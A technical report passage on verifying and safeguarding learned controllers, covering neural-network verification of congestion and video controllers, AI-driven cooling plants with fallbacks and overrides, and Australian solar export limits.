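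One of two ways to close the gap is to use an exact tool, which considers each combination of positive and zero ReLUs, as in the last paragraph. There are four cases here, but a network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ. Checking t decisions in a row requires t copies of the network and up to 2ᵗⁿ cases. Practical tools discard many cases early, but verification still works best on small networks because the number of cases grows so quickly.

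The other way is to split the input range and apply the interval method to each part. For y between 0 and 0.5, the first ReLU is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. For y between 0.5 and 1, the two limits swap. The output is at most 1.5 in both halves, so one split proves the rule. With N equal slices of y, the method gives an upper limit of 1 + 1/N, or 1.2 for five slices and 1.02 for fifty. No number of slices would prove a limit of 0.9, because the input x = 1, y = 0.5 is a counterexample with an output of 1.

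### whiRL: checking sequences of decisions

Eliyahu and colleagues built the tool whiRL to check sequences of decisions, since each of a controller's decisions affects its next measurements. The user specifies how one state can lead to another and how many steps, k, to examine. The tool joins k copies of the controller's neural network and passes the result to the verification engine Marabou.

For Aurora, each state contained three measurements for each of the last ten rate changes, or 30 inputs. At every step, each history dropped its oldest measurement and added a new one. The team tested four rules. "Excellent" conditions meant no packet loss and a delay within 1 per cent of its minimum. "Heavy loss" meant the same short delay, but at least twice as many packets sent as received, which can happen on a link with a small buffer.

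| Conditions | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Eventually change the rate | No counterexample for up to 10 steps |
| Excellent | Eventually raise the rate | Refuted with 2 steps |
| Heavy loss | Lower the rate at once | Refuted with 1 step |
| Heavy loss | Eventually lower the rate | No counterexample for up to 8 steps |

In the first refuted case, Aurora kept lowering its rate under excellent conditions until it reached the minimum and stayed there. In the other, it held its rate steady despite high and fluctuating losses. The tool took only seconds to check each of the first three rules. The last rule took seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, the tool had produced no answer after 24 hours.

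Eliyahu and colleagues also examined Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM, which assigns computing jobs to a cluster. Pensieve could stream a short video at the lowest quality even when the connection allowed better. In runs of up to eight steps, the tool found no case where Pensieve kept choosing higher quality on a very poor connection. DeepRM broke three of its four rules, including both rules that required it to wait when the cluster was full.

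These results apply to modified versions of the three systems. Aurora originally used a smooth function that Marabou could not handle, so the team replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. Eliyahu and colleagues also caution that some of the original systems have handwritten checks that can override the network, and that more or different training might remove the faults. More of the same training did not help Aurora, which satisfied two of the four rules after the first of seven training episodes and only the same two at the end. The team suspects that the training reward penalised some kinds of bad behaviour much more than others. If a vendor promises to train a fault away, the operator should ask what the vendor will change about the training.

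Amir and colleagues removed the limit on the number of steps for some rules with a method called k-induction. Suppose a tool proves that, from any starting state, three consecutive decisions under excellent conditions always include a rate increase. Then a run of 1,000 decisions under those conditions must include one too, because it contains three consecutive decisions. With this method, the team proved rules for Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM that the original whiRL could not. If the tool instead finds three consecutive decisions without an increase, the rule may still hold, because the system might never reach the state they start from. The team then has to try longer sequences, which take more computation to check.

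### Canopy: certificates during training

When verification refutes a rule, the vendor has to retrain the network, with no guarantee that the next version will pass. Yang and colleagues therefore brought verification into the training of Orca. They first called their system C3, and the final paper is titled *Canopy*. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

Canopy uses two kinds of rule, and the team trained and tested separate models for each. Under the performance rule, the sender must not increase its window when recent delays have been in the top quarter of the normalised range, or reduce it when they have been in the bottom quarter. Under the robustness rule, an error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay may change the window by at most 1 per cent.

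At each training step, the program applies the interval method to Orca's network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. It divides the range of delays into five slices and calculates what share of the resulting range of outputs obeys the rule. If the window must not grow and its calculated change lies between −4 and +6 packets, that share is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. Training then maximises

(1 − λ) × ordinary reward + λ × verification reward.

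The team set λ to 0.25. A graded score gives the training program something to improve, whereas a pass-or-fail score would nearly always be a fail early in training.

Yang and colleagues tested Canopy on 22 emulated links, 18 with artificial changes in capacity and 4 based on real measurements, including some from commercial mobile networks. At each step they checked 50 slices and counted the step as certified only if every slice passed. For long delays, 50 to 66 per cent of Canopy's steps were certified, 2.2 to 3.6 times as many as Orca's. For short delays, 62 to 71 per cent were certified, 1.8 to 6.5 times as many as Orca's. The model trained for robustness reached 44 to 70 per cent, compared with less than 5 per cent for Orca.

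In use, the network's 95th percentile of queueing delay, which only the slowest 5 per cent exceed, was also 7 to 38 per cent lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29 to 78 per cent lower on links with large ones. Link utilisation was comparable.

Even so, about a third to a half of steps lacked a certificate under the performance rule. The rule may still have held at some of these steps, because the interval method can fail to prove a rule that holds. The certificates are also narrower than whiRL's proofs, because the program varies only the delay and keeps throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values measured in that step. A certificate therefore does not cover the same delay at a different throughput. Canopy is better evidence for its training method than for a guarantee that an operator could write into a contract.

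Falling back to Cubic at uncertified steps would not guarantee that the performance rule is met either. Cubic responds mainly to loss, so it can keep increasing its window while delays grow.

### Wider ranges in 2026

By 2026, researchers were checking rules over much larger input ranges. Many earlier checks had started from one chosen input and varied it slightly, so engineers had to guess where a fault might be. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead compare two copies of the same network across the whole operating range. One copy receives the measurements x and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change. The rule has the form

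f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every permitted x and s,

where π(x) is the network's choice, f measures the difference between the two choices and d is the tolerance. The form covers robustness, where small errors must not cause large changes, and monotonicity, where a change in one input must not move the output the wrong way.

The team's tool, diffRL, lists every pair of choices that would break the rule and checks each pair with a separate query. Pensieve chooses among six video quality levels, and the rule is that higher throughput must not lower its choice by three or more levels. Only six pairs would break this rule, so diffRL needs six queries to check it, each with a ten-minute time limit.

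For Pensieve, the tool settled most queries when each input could vary over the middle 60 or 80 per cent of its range, but far fewer when the inputs could vary over their full ranges. With ten independent inputs, the middle 80 per cent of each range covers only about 11 per cent of all combinations (0.8¹⁰). It also leaves out the extremes, such as an almost empty video buffer, where an operator would most want an assurance.

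Smaller networks were easier to check. Verification left roughly 45 per cent fewer queries undecided for a Pensieve network with about 27,000 parameters than for one with 103,000, although the two performed almost equally well in training. An operator can therefore reasonably ask a vendor for the smallest network that performs well enough. Using more than one verification engine also helps, because about 60 per cent of the queries resolved for the larger network were settled by only one of the two engines.

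The most striking fault was in CMARS, a learned controller that assigns radio capacity to slices of a mobile network. In a lightly loaded network, changing its inputs, which are on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.001 raised the allocation from 3 to 29 of about 30 units. Zangooei and colleagues suggest that such cases were rare in the training data and that standard performance measures would probably not reveal them. An attacker who could slightly alter the measurements might use such a fault to take capacity from other slices.

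### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the exact weights that the tool examined. Zangooei and colleagues checked Pensieve at several stages of training and found that some queries that had been safe became unsafe after further training, so an update can break a rule even if it only trains the same network further. The operator therefore needs a new proof for each update, as well as the tests described in "Admitting and updating a vendor's controller". *Mutant* (Pappone, Sacco and Esposito, 2025) proposes a congestion controller that keeps learning while it runs, so a proof about its weights may no longer apply once they change.

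A proof depends on the ranges in the query as much as on the controller's weights. The whiRL team defined excellent conditions as a delay of at most 1.01 times the minimum and calls such figures somewhat arbitrary. Its result for Aurora does not cover a delay of 1.02 times the minimum. A monitor could switch to the fallback when live measurements leave the proven range.

The proof also depends on a model of the network. The model in whiRL may include changes that could never happen. These can produce false counterexamples, but they do not weaken a proof, because the rule then holds in more situations than necessary. A model that leaves out something real is more dangerous. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes that Aurora trained with one sender, one receiver and one link, mostly at low congestion. A proof about how one sender responds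 to its own measurements does not establish that a thousand such senders will share a link fairly or keep its delay low.

A controller that obeys a rule is not necessarily useful. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a neural network that always gives the same output is perfectly robust and never moves in the wrong direction. Zheng and colleagues argue that proven properties of a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system. A mobile operator, for example, would have to show that a rule about resource blocks helps to keep a promised data rate.

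The verification tools in these studies need the controller's weights, which a vendor may keep secret for commercial reasons. That vendor would have to run the checks itself or give the weights to an independent laboratory. The operator could still write the rules and input ranges, and require a new result for each version. A Simplex monitor works without the weights, but the operator cannot use it to find out in advance where the controller will fail.

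### Neural xApps

Of these cases, CMARS is the closest to a neural xApp, because it divides radio capacity among slices, which an xApp could also do. It has 19 inputs, and its smaller versions have only two hidden layers of 32 neurons. For those versions, one engine settled every query within the time limit, including 210 on the robustness rule for the 30-unit version. Complete answers are therefore possible for a small allocator with a fixed set of inputs. But the queries covered only single decisions by the network on its own, without a RIC, late measurements or other vendors' xApps.

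*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, August 2026) describes how much harder live conditions are. Measurements arrive late and as averages, the numbers of users and cells keep changing, and independently developed applications may take conflicting actions. The survey treats verification as one part of making such controllers trustworthy, alongside robustness, explainability and runtime monitoring, and also calls for ways to roll back a faulty controller.

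The changing number of users makes verification especially difficult. Lu and colleagues discuss designs that can handle it, such as graph neural networks, which can process any number of related items, but whiRL accepts only simpler networks with a fixed number of inputs. Smaller design choices can also rule out a tool. Zangooei and colleagues could not use Marabou on their version of Pensieve because Marabou does not support the way that network splits its inputs into groups. xApps that run on large language models are even harder to verify. Zheng and colleagues report severe difficulties in applying formal verification directly to models of that size.

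An operator can limit such xApps at the output instead. In xTRUCE's simulations, a user's share of the spectrum could change by at most 0.25 per epoch. Applied to a slice with 30 units, the same rule would have held CMARS to 10 units instead of 29 in the first epoch after the faulty decision, and the operator would not have needed access to its weights. The allocation could still have reached 29 four epochs later if the controller had kept outputting that value.

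## Cooling plants: a learned controller above conventional equipment controls

Learned controllers have run live cooling plants since at least 2018, first in data centres and then in other large buildings. By contrast, most evidence on learned control of mobile networks comes from simulations and laboratory tests.

A large cooling plant circulates chilled water through a building, where the water absorbs heat. Chillers, which work like refrigerators, move that heat into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. A learned controller usually chooses only the setpoints, such as the chilled water temperature, every few minutes, and conventional controllers in the equipment hold them. The learned part is therefore the slower layer, as in Orca. The operator can keep the older control program as a fallback.

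### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's first system only advised its staff, as Evans and Gao explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Its neural networks had learned from past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit. Managers then decided whether to follow the advice, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

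This version produced the well-known 40 per cent saving in cooling energy, in a test at one live data centre. It also cut the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15 per cent, which would lower a site's PUE from 1.2 to 1.17. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still presents the result as one for Google's whole fleet and as a 15 per cent improvement in PUE itself, which would lower the same site's PUE to 1.02. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that a 2018 paper criticised the 40 per cent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

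Staff found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let a new version control the cooling directly at several sites. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based controller that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and looks for the settings that will use the least energy. It discards options whose effects it cannot predict confidently and checks the rest against constraints the data-centre operators defined. The on-site control system then checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before carrying them out.

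If the controller breaks a safety constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state. Staff can also end AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over. The transfer is gradual, to avoid sudden changes in the equipment. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the site among the safety measures, but do not state how long the site waits for a missing command before it falls back.

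Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Energy use per unit of cooling was still 12 per cent lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30 per cent lower nine months later. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the controller's effect from other changes, such as new equipment or a different computing load. Google owned both the data centres and DeepMind, so the case is a poor guide to dealing with an outside vendor.

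### One decision, from measurement to setpoint

DeepMind and Google later tested a similar algorithm in other organisations' buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two sites with Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems, the conventional software that runs such plants. The team called its learned controller BCOOLER.

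BCOOLER received new readings every five minutes and had about a minute to decide. It used 50 of the 176 available measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were running.

BCOOLER then generated candidate commands, each with 12 parts, including the water temperature for each chiller, the number of pumps and the flow of water to the cooling towers. Even with four values for each continuous setting, there were about 10 million combinations. The software dropped combinations that broke a command limit as it built them, which left about 100,000. It generated more candidates near the previous command than far from it so that it could make fine adjustments.

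Next, ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on the measurements with outcome limits over the following 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but different random starting weights, so disagreement between them indicated uncertainty. For an upper limit u, BCOOLER kept candidate a only if

μ(a) + α σ(a) ≤ u.

Here μ is the average of the networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and the team set α to 1. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 7.2°C. A candidate with a predicted peak of 7.0°C and a standard deviation of 0.1°C passes, because μ + ασ is 7.1°C. If the standard deviation is 0.3°C, the sum is 7.3°C and BCOOLER discards the candidate.

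BCOOLER usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5 per cent of decisions, it instead favoured promising candidates with uncertain predictions, to collect data on settings it had rarely tried. These candidates had to pass the same filter.

The chosen command went to the building management system, which ran its own safety checks and could change the command before passing it to the equipment.

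The plant's previous hand-written control program, the Sequence of Operations, served as the fallback. It took over automatically if no candidate passed the filter or if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Trane and the BCOOLER team could also end AI control by hand, after which Trane had to flip a switch to restore it. BCOOLER's tolerance rule switches control only after a violation, whereas a Simplex monitor switches before one. Switching afterward is acceptable for limits that a plant can briefly exceed without harm, but not for limits that protect equipment from sudden damage.

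### Who wrote the limits

The published accounts describe the limits in different amounts of detail:

| Limits | Type | Who wrote them | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first check | Not specified | Data-centre operators | Cloud controller |
| Google, second check | Not specified | Not specified | Control system on site |
| Trane trials, 59 constraints on actions | Command limits | Facility managers, Trane and the BCOOLER team | BCOOLER |
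| Trane trials, 24 constraints on measurements | Outcome limits | Facility managers, Trane and the BCOOLER team | BCOOLER, using predictions |
| Trane trials, final safety checks | Checks on commands | Not specified | Building management system |

BCOOLER could guarantee the 59 command limits, such as one site's permitted range of 4.4 to 11.1°C for a chiller's setpoint, because checking them required no forecast. The 24 outcome limits held only if the networks predicted correctly. Luo and colleagues accepted this because the sites could tolerate small violations.

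Both sets of limits were in the vendor's software, so only the building management system could have blocked a forbidden command from a faulty version of BCOOLER. The team retrained the networks every day, which would not change the written limits but would change the predictions that BCOOLER used to check the outcome limits. A proof of the kind described in the previous section would therefore have been out of date within 24 hours.

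To reduce wear, one command limit prevented a chiller from turning on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching a chiller off, BCOOLER therefore had to predict whether the others would provide enough cooling for two hours. The networks could not forecast that far ahead, so the team wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers instead of leaving that decision to the networks.

An operator can save energy by limiting an outcome instead of a setpoint. In one case, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 7.2°C, but a chiller's own thermometer read 1.1°C higher than the one in the pipe. Setting the chiller to 7.2°C therefore delivered water that measured 6.1°C in the pipe, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3°C, which a 7.2°C limit on the chiller's setpoint would have prevented. However, if a technician corrected the chiller's thermometer,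 the same setting could put the water 1.1°C over the limit until BCOOLER adapted or the fallback took over.

### Two trials in commercial buildings

One trial took place on a university campus and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months. BCOOLER and the conventional program controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather and with similar demand for cooling. The team left out the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions could still affect the plant. It grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and weighted the differences by the time spent in each group.

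*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists BCOOLER's energy savings as about 9 per cent on the campus and 13 per cent in the mixed-use building. These results are much stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance. Engineers had also tuned the conventional program before the trials, which made it harder to beat.

BCOOLER saved more in cool weather and at low load. It had fewer choices when it was hot and the machines were near full capacity. Suppose a controller saves 15 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones, and energy use is otherwise the same in both. A site with 60 per cent cool hours would save 11 per cent, and one with 40 per cent would save 9 per cent. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for savings broken down by weather and load, and weight them to match conditions at its own site.

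The savings also grew during the trial for which the team published a graph. Luo and colleagues suggest more training data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible causes. The team could not run two versions side by side for long enough to measure how much each part of the design contributed.

BCOOLER met the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional program did. Both controllers broke some limits that the team had set too tightly and later corrected. The learned controller therefore seems to have been about as reliable as the conventional one in ordinary operation. The paper does not report how often control returned to the fallback, although the team did investigate cases where faulty data caused this.

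### Constraints that nobody had written down

Working out the right limits took a lot of time. Facility managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to state every limit in advance as a formula. Some limits also depended on values that the managers chose and might change later.

The first constraint lists contained conflicts. Sometimes the filter removed every candidate action, and the team had to work out with Trane which constraints were incompatible. In other cases, the conventional program took actions that BCOOLER's constraints ruled out, so the team and Trane relaxed those constraints. A limit can therefore also be too strict, and an operator needs a procedure for loosening it without removing necessary protection.

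The plant also changed. Dirt and mineral deposits gradually make a chiller less efficient, until cleaning suddenly restores its performance. Sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. Several times during the experiments, engineers changed the software that turned BCOOLER's commands into instructions for the equipment. Any of these changes can make the learned controller's predictions less accurate, even if the controller stays the same.

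The early networks that supplied the filter's predictions made little use of the proposed commands. They had been trained on less than a year of data from the conventional program, which had kept many settings constant, so they could predict well from weather and load alone. A network like this gives almost the same prediction for every candidate command, so it cannot distinguish a safe command from an unsafe one, even though its average error is low.

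The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, running two chillers at low load should use more energy than running one. To fix it, the team chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained the networks only on data from BCOOLER's operation, even though the team had about ten times as much data from the conventional program. An operator can ask a vendor for the same kind of test without seeing the weights.

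### 2,000 hours without a violation

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The controller set the fan speeds and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. During 2024, the operator gave it control of more units in stages, from 4 of the 11 in a room to 6 and then all 11.

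The temperature limits entered training as penalties. If T is the temperature of the air supplied to the servers and ρ is the safety threshold, training deducted a multiple of

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ)).

This expression is 0.13 at 2 degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at 2 degrees above it. The penalty discourages high temperatures but does not rule them out, because a large enough energy saving could outweigh it. In the SafeSlice study, a controller trained with a penalty alone repeatedly exceeded its delay limit. For data centres, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes stronger protection that combines projection onto a set of safe commands with tests in a simulated copy of the plant before deployment.

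In about 2,000 hours of operation, Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the safety or operating limits. Relative to the servers' energy use, the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy than under conventional control. The comparison is weaker than the one in the Trane trials, because the 21 per cent figure compares a 24-hour period in November with a few hours in May. The Zhan team's measure also leaves out the chillers that supply the cold water. In one room, the units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts, while the servers used more than 540.

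Every hour of data can be used to measure savings, but a rare failure may not appear in the data at all. If n independent hours pass without a violation, the 95 per cent upper limit on the hourly rate is about 3/n. For 2,000 hours, that limit is about one violation every 670 hours, or 13 in a year of continuous operation. The true rate may be far lower, but these data are not enough to show that. Lowering the upper limit to one violation a year would take about 26,000 hours, or three years, without a violation. Strictly, the count would also restart whenever the weights changed, so a controller that retrains daily, as BCOOLER did, could never build up such a record for one version.

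### What operators and suppliers disclosed by 2026

Meta's learned controller sets only the airflow, a narrower task than BCOOLER's. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) describes a pilot of the controller that began in 2021. The air must stay within fixed limits of 18 to 30°C and 13 to 80 per cent relative humidity. Meta trained the controller in a simulator, and had earlier warned that experiments on a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power (Meta, 2022).

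The pilot cut fan energy by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average, and Meta reports that temperatures stayed within specification. In 2024 the company was extending the controller to its other existing data centres. Its account does not describe a fallback or a manual override. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that most of the company's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, so the savings may not carry over to newer sites.

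Outside suppliers now offer learned controllers for liquid cooling. Phaidra (2026), whose co-founder Jim Gao worked on Google's system, announced tests of its controller at the data-centre company CoreWeave in March. The controller sends setpoints to the units that supply coolant to the servers. When thousands of processors start work together, a conventional controller reacts only after the coolant warms up, three to five minutes later. Phaidra's controller uses the servers' power draw as an early warning and, by the company's account, responds in under 10 seconds.

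Phaidra claims that this reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80 per cent, and that it and CoreWeave are extending the controller across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, reports a reduction from 5–6°C to about 1°C, while its blog post about a 100-megawatt cluster reports a reduction from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C. The figures may come from different sites, but all are the supplier's own. The March announcement does not mention limits, overrides or failures.

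Phaidra also suggests using the steadier temperatures to run warmer coolant, which reduces the work of the chillers but could remove the margin that conventional control needs as a fallback. Suppose the coolant must stay below 45°C, and overshoots by 6°C under conventional control but by only 1°C under the learned controller. The operator could then raise the setpoint from just under 39°C to just under 44°C. If the learned controller then failed, the next surge under conventional control could take the coolant to almost 50°C. To prevent this, the fallback would have to cool the coolant by about 5°C before the surge, or the operator would have to hold back new computing jobs. Processors slow down when they get too hot, so overheating is more likely to reduce computing output than to damage hardware.

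Other projects are at an earlier stage. The data centre operator NTT Data and the cooling manufacturer Daikin planned to begin a joint trial in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review from September, finds that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

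The accounts from Google, Meta and Phaidra give percentages for energy or temperature, but not the number of rejected commands or handovers to conventional control. Operators and vendors could log both automatically. A buyer could ask for these records and the operating hours of each controller version, and check whether conventional control kept the plant within its limits each time it took over.

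## Australian solar and batteries: limits set by the network and obeyed by vendors' devices

A home with solar panels has an inverter, which converts the panels' output into the alternating current the grid uses. The manufacturer often stays connected to the inverter over the internet. If the home also has a battery, an aggregator may decide when the battery charges and discharges. An aggregator is a company that runs many homes' devices as a group. The distribution company, which owns the local lines and transformers, does not run these devices but has to keep its network within safe limits. Australian distribution companies have therefore begun to send homes operating envelopes, which are limits on how much power a home may import from or export to the grid during a stated period.

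An operating envelope applies to any controller, learned or not. The Australian field results do not distinguish between the two, so they are evidence about limits that many vendors' devices must obey, not about learned control specifically. But they come from tens of thousands of real homes, whereas the neural network under Simplex ran a microgrid only in a simulator.

### Why fixed limits waste capacity

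Rooftop solar on Australia's main grid grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2018 to 25 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Sun’s out, load’s gone* (2026). In South Australia, rooftop solar capacity is close to 90 per cent of the state's peak demand.

So much solar causes two problems. Locally, exports raise the voltage on a street's lines and can overload the transformer. Across a state, they can leave too little demand for the large power stations that keep the grid stable. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO)'s *2024 minimum demand and emergency backstop* explains that some of these stations have to stay on, and that each has a minimum output. AEMO can turn down large generators through the electricity market, but not most rooftop systems. In September 2026, Vorrath and Hannam (2026) reported in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* that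 grid demand had fallen to 2 megawatts (MW) in one state.

The simplest remedy is a fixed export limit. Since December 2017, South Australia has limited exports from new systems to 5 kilowatts (kW) per phase (a phase is a live wire supplying a building, which has one to three of them). But a fixed limit has to be low enough for the worst hours, such as a mild, sunny Sunday when people use little power. The same limit applies on a winter evening, when the lines have spare capacity and a battery could usefully export more.

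### Forecasts and network models in the Tesla trial

Setting a time-varying limit starts with a forecast of how much power the customers on a line will use and generate. A model of the network then calculates how much more they can export before a line or transformer reaches its limit.

SA Power Networks, South Australia's distribution company, tested this with Tesla in a field trial from July 2019 to December 2020. The trial used the first 1,000 homes in Tesla's virtual power plant, a fleet of home solar and battery systems that Tesla coordinates like a single power station. *Analysis of the VPP dynamic network constraint management* (O’Neil, Reedman and colleagues, 2020) describes the interface the two companies designed, through which SA Power Networks published the limits and Tesla's software received them.

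SA Power Networks modelled 25 daily profiles of half-hourly limits: one for workdays and one for non-workdays in each month, plus one for heatwaves. The profiles account for the season and time of day, but not for events on a particular day, such as a line failure.

The normal export limit was 5 kW per customer. With varying limits, the yearly average could rise to 8 kW across the whole day, but only to 6 kW in daylight. If half the day is light, the average limit at night would be about 10 kW. Most of the gain therefore goes to homes with batteries, which can export after sunset. In winter, the average could reach 10 kW across the whole day and 8 kW in daylight.

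Location also mattered. From May to August, every transformer serving the virtual power plant could allow the maximum increase, but fewer than 20 per cent could do so all year.

These capacity gains are modelled. O'Neil and colleagues assumed the network model was correct and did not test its accuracy or examine how much of the extra capacity Tesla's batteries used. They left it to the project's final report to assess whether the batteries stayed within the network's limits, so their analysis gives no compliance rate and no results on what the batteries did when they lost contact. The trial involved only one aggregator, so it could not show how several vendors' fleets behave on the same transformer. Evidence on compliance comes from SA Power Networks' later flexible exports scheme, which began in July 2023.

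### Equal shares or more exported energy

Once the model has calculated the spare capacity, the distribution company has to divide it among homes. Suppose a transformer can carry 50 kW from a street to the rest of the grid, and homes with old fixed limits are forecast to export 20 kW. That leaves 30 kW for twenty homes with operating envelopes, or 1.5 kW each if divided equally.

Some of that capacity may go unused. If eight of the homes are charging their batteries and have nothing to export, the other twelve can export only 18 kW between them. Dividing the 30 kW among those twelve would raise their limit to 2.5 kW each, but the distribution company would need to know in advance which homes will export. An aggregator could then gain by overstating its planned exports, just as an xApp could gain by exaggerating its target under xTRUCE.

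Equal shares can also waste capacity because of where homes are on the line. A home at the far end usually raises the voltage there more than a home near the transformer does. Suppose now that voltage is the tightest limit and that it may rise by 6 volts at the end of the line. Each kilowatt exported raises it by 0.1 volts from any of the ten near homes and by 0.3 volts from any of the ten far ones. No home can export more than 5 kW. All three of these divisions use exactly the permitted 6 volts:

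| Rule | Each near home | Each far home | Total export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 1.5 kW | 1.5 kW | 30 kW |
| At least 1 kW for everyone | 3 kW | 1 kW | 40 kW |
| Largest total | 5 kW | 0.33 kW | 53 kW |

Setting limits to maximize total exports lets households export over three-quarters more power than equal limits do. But a family at the far end of the line would earn much less from the same panels than a family near the transformer, for a reason it could not have known when it bought them. Equal limits are easier to explain and check. Guaranteeing each household a minimum limit recovers part of the energy lost under equal limits, and the distribution company can state that minimum in a contract.

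None of these rules protects better than the others against homes that ignore their limits. If a fifth of the homes in each group exported 5 kW anyway, the voltage would rise by 8.8 volts in all three cases.

The trial suggests that a reasonable compromise is to vary the limit over time and between transformers, while treating neighbours on the same transformer alike. A distribution company can gain a lot this way because capacity differed so much by season and by transformer. It can also reward homes for accepting control. South Australian customers with access to flexible exports choose between a fixed limit of 1.5 kW per phase and a variable one of up to 10 kW, and about 85 to 90 per cent choose the variable limit, according to AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025).

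### From the network's server to the inverter

The variable limits reach homes through the Common Smart Inverter Profile – Australia (CSIP-AUS), a guide to using IEEE 2030.5, which is an international standard for messages between electricity companies and customers' devices. *NSW Emergency Backstop Project Update 1* (2025) describes how the distribution company's server can signal compliant inverters over the internet to reduce exports temporarily or pause generation. Each such instruction in IEEE 2030.5 has a start time and a duration, so an operating envelope expires by itself, unlike the A1 policies in Open RAN, which stay in force until somebody deletes them.

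The limit applies at the home's connection to the grid, so the inverter must account for household use. With an export limit of 1.5 kW and household use of 3 kW, the system may produce 4.5 kW. When a 2 kW kettle switches off, production must fall to 2.5 kW. A fast control loop in the home makes this adjustment, while the distribution company only sets the limit. For the inverter, the envelope is an outcome limit, because the result depends on the household as well as the inverter's command. The distribution company is concerned with different outcomes, the voltage and the load on the transformer, which depend on every home on the line.

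Three figures determine how well the arrangement works in South Australia.

- **How often limits can change.** The Tesla trial set a limit for each half-hour. Under flexible exports, each site communicates with SA Power Networks' server every hour.
- **How long a reading covers.** AEMO checked compliance with meter data for five-minute intervals.
- **What happens without a connection.** After a period without contact, the site returns to a default export limit of 1.5 kW per phase, which the installer has programmed in advance.

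The length of the metering interval matters because an average can hide a peak. A home that exports 3 kW for two minutes and 0.5 kW for the next three averages 1.5 kW and complies. If all twenty homes did this at the same time, they would send 60 kW through the transformer for two minutes. The transformer heats up slowly and may tolerate that, but the voltage would rise immediately. In Western Australia, the electricity retailer Synergy checks its customers' homes with half-hour data, which can hide longer peaks.

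The default limit can be too high or too low when many homes lose contact at once. If all twenty homes did, they could export 20 × 1.5 = 30 kW, exactly what the transformer can take from them. But if sunny weather and low demand had reduced the available capacity to 20 kW, they could exceed it by half. One failed server at a manufacturer could cut off all the homes if they had the same brand of inverter. AEMO therefore recommends planning for large outages, in which many sites switch to the default together. It also warns that a sudden loss of contact when demand is high could hold back exports that the grid needs.

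### When some homes ignore the limit

Suppose the twenty homes again share 30 kW, so each may export 1.5 kW. If four of them ignore the limit and export 5 kW each, the total is 16 × 1.5 + 4 × 5 = 44 kW. To bring the total back to 30 kW, the other sixteen must share the remaining 10 kW, which is 0.625 kW each.

In general, let C be the shared capacity, n the number of homes, r the share of homes that obey and m the export of a home that does not. The highest safe limit for the obedient homes is

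e = (C − (1 − r) n m) / (r n).

| Homes that obey | Safe limit for each of them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 kW |
| 95% | 1.32 kW |
| 90% | 1.11 kW |
| 80% | 0.625 kW |
| 70% | 0 kW |

If fewer than 70 per cent of the homes comply, total exports exceed 30 kW even if the compliant homes export nothing. The distribution company therefore needs an estimate of compliance, as well as the capacity of its lines and transformers, to calculate a safe limit. Poor compliance lowers that limit, which reduces how much customers with working devices can export.

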